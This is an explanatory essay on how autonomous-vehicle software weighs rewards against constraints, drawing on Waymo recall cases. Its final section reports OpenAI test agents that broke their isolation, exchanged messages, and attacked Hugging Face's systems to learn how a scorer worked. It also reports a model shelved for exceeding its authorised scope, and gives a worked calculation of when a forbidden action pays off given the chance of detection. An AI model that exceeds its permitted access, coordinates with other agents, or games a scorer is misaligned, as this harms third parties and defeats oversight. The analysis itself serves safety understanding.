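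In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes these violations to software features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, rather than to a failure to recognise the bus. While the car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle and moved it out of the way, overriding the requirement to stay stopped.

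The courtesy features predated the problem, which began with a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 and changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. A hypothetical planner shows how a change in prediction can cause such a problem. The planner subtracts 100 from its reward for passing a stopped school bus. For each second that the car may be obstructing a priority vehicle, it also subtracts 5 times the estimated probability that the car is obstructing one.

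| Estimated probability of obstructing | Penalty per second of waiting | Wait after which moving off scores better |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 2,000 seconds |
| 10% | 0.5 | 200 seconds |
| 50% | 2.5 | 40 seconds |

The car waits longer than any bus stops under the old predictions in the top row, but under the new ones in the bottom row it sets off while children may still be boarding, even though both penalties are unchanged. Waymo has not published how its planner weighs these considerations, so its software may work differently. But the example fits the finding of Booth and colleagues that a reward function that works well in one set-up can fail when another part of the set-up changes.

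A larger penalty for passing the bus would only lengthen the wait before the car passed it. A constraint that the car must not move while the lights are flashing would keep it stopped however long they flashed. Waymo's remedy is close to such a constraint. The updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped, and Waymo had installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

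Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the behaviour. Before deciding on a recall, its Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is relevant to whether the fleet adds to the danger, but a human driver who illegally passes a bus can still get a ticket, however common the violation is.

### Violations after the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the update was an adequate remedy, because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

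Both statements can be true. Incidents between late November and March could make up the majority, and later software may have solved the problem. Citation counts are also incomplete, because somebody has to record each violation and issue a ticket, and schools close for much of the summer. NHTSA's stated aims include finding the causes of the later incidents, so it would be premature to attribute them to the faulty priorities Waymo described in its recall.

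In at least one case, the immediate cause was a remote employee's wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car sent a query to Waymo's remote staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, and there was no crash.

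A different penalty would have changed nothing here if the software took the employee's answer as fact. Even a strict ban on passing active school buses would have let the car go, because the answer told the software that the ban did not apply. The rule for using human advice is a more promising target. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and employees are right 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

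$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%.$$

The car should get a second person's judgment or wait, because a wrong decision to go could kill a child, while an unnecessary wait delays an empty car by perhaps a minute.

### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

Waymo has recalled its software twice in 2026 because cars drove into closed parts of freeways. The first recall covered 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both.

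| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway service begins to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight further incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
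| 11 November | California bans Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, with no final remedy yet |

Waymo's explanation does not make clear how much of the problem lay in how the software ranks hazards. Waymo says the six Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures. Changing that ranking would not have helped them, because the software cannot prioritise a construction zone it has not detected. A reliable list from the road authorities is more useful for planned closures, and Waymo introduced measures to identify such zones in advance.

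The Bay Area incidents are harder to classify. If a car recognised the cones but entered the closed lane to avoid something else, its weighting of hazards was at fault. An absolute ban on entering closed lanes would prevent that, but it would also stop the car from swerving into an empty closed lane to avoid a lorry. The car has to compare the dangers, so its designers must again decide how much weight to give each one. Waymo's update gave construction zones more weight against other hazards, improved recognition, and made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. Slowing down is a sound response to uncertainty because it reduces the harm from either mistake. It also addresses a passenger's report, in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), that his car had sped up among construction signs and lights, with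 police in the distance.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and banned them until the company shows that its corrections work. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

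*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the second recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The 11 incidents in the autumn, after 13 in the spring, show that the June update was insufficient. The counts alone do not show whether it reduced the incident rate, which depends on how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. Until Waymo publishes more about the autumn incidents, nobody outside the company can tell whether the main fault was in recognition, priorities or both.

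None of the closed-lane incidents in the second recall caused a collision or injury, and Waymo's overall injury record remains far better than that of human drivers. California still banned the cars from freeways. In effect, it treated a construction zone with workers in it as a forbidden state, rather than averaging the incidents into Waymo's overall record. Waymo could still operate on ordinary streets, so the ban applied only where the cars had repeatedly broken the limit. The cars can obey this constraint without recognizing cones, but it gives up every freeway trip to prevent a small number of bad ones.

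### A lost hand signal and flooded roads

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars behave at junctions where police officers direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but then temporarily lost sight of the officer. The fullest account, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), is second-hand. It dates the crash to 8 May 2026 and says the car stopped at the officer's signal before passing traffic blocked its view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

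If that account is right, the car most likely failed because it did not remember the officer's signal to stop. It could no longer see the signal, and a policy that responds only to the current view cannot follow an instruction that is out of sight. The remedy would be to augment the state with one bit that is set when an officer tells the car to stop and cleared when the officer waves it on or leaves. Without that bit, a larger crash penalty might have made the car more hesitant, but it would have hesitated at every clear junction. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, but the public accounts do not establish whether it added such a record.

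Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers a May recall, that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. The cars detected the water, so perception was not the whole problem. They either responded too weakly to the danger or underestimated the depth. A rule to stop before any flooded lane would prevent the weak response, but it would also strand cars at shallow puddles unless they could judge depth. Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

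A Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. No specification error has been established in this crash either.

### Software agents that exceeded their limits

Software agents can also pursue a score at the expense of a limit. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of cyber capabilities, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, published its own investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

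According to METR, the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. The agents acted outside their permitted limits to get this information. This is consistent with a task incentive overriding a constraint, but it does not identify a particular faulty reward in the agents' training.

A penalty for exceeding the limits works only to the extent that the people running the test can detect violations. Suppose an agent expects to gain 10 points from a forbidden action and would lose 50 if caught. If the chance of being caught is 1 in 10, the expected penalty is 5 points, so the agent still expects a net gain of 5. A penalty above 100 points would turn that into an expected net loss, but only if the chance of detection did not fall.

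Isolating the agents was a different kind of constraint, because it was meant to hold regardless of their goals. It failed in practice, so stronger barriers would have been more useful than a clearer instruction to stay inside them. The number of agents made containment harder. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 99.9% chance of keeping to its limits, the chance that at least one would break them would be about 70%. These agents were not independent, because they could communicate, and one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others.

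In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. A better reward might eventually correct this, and outside controls on what the model can reach would limit the damage in the meantime, but OpenAI chose not to release it.
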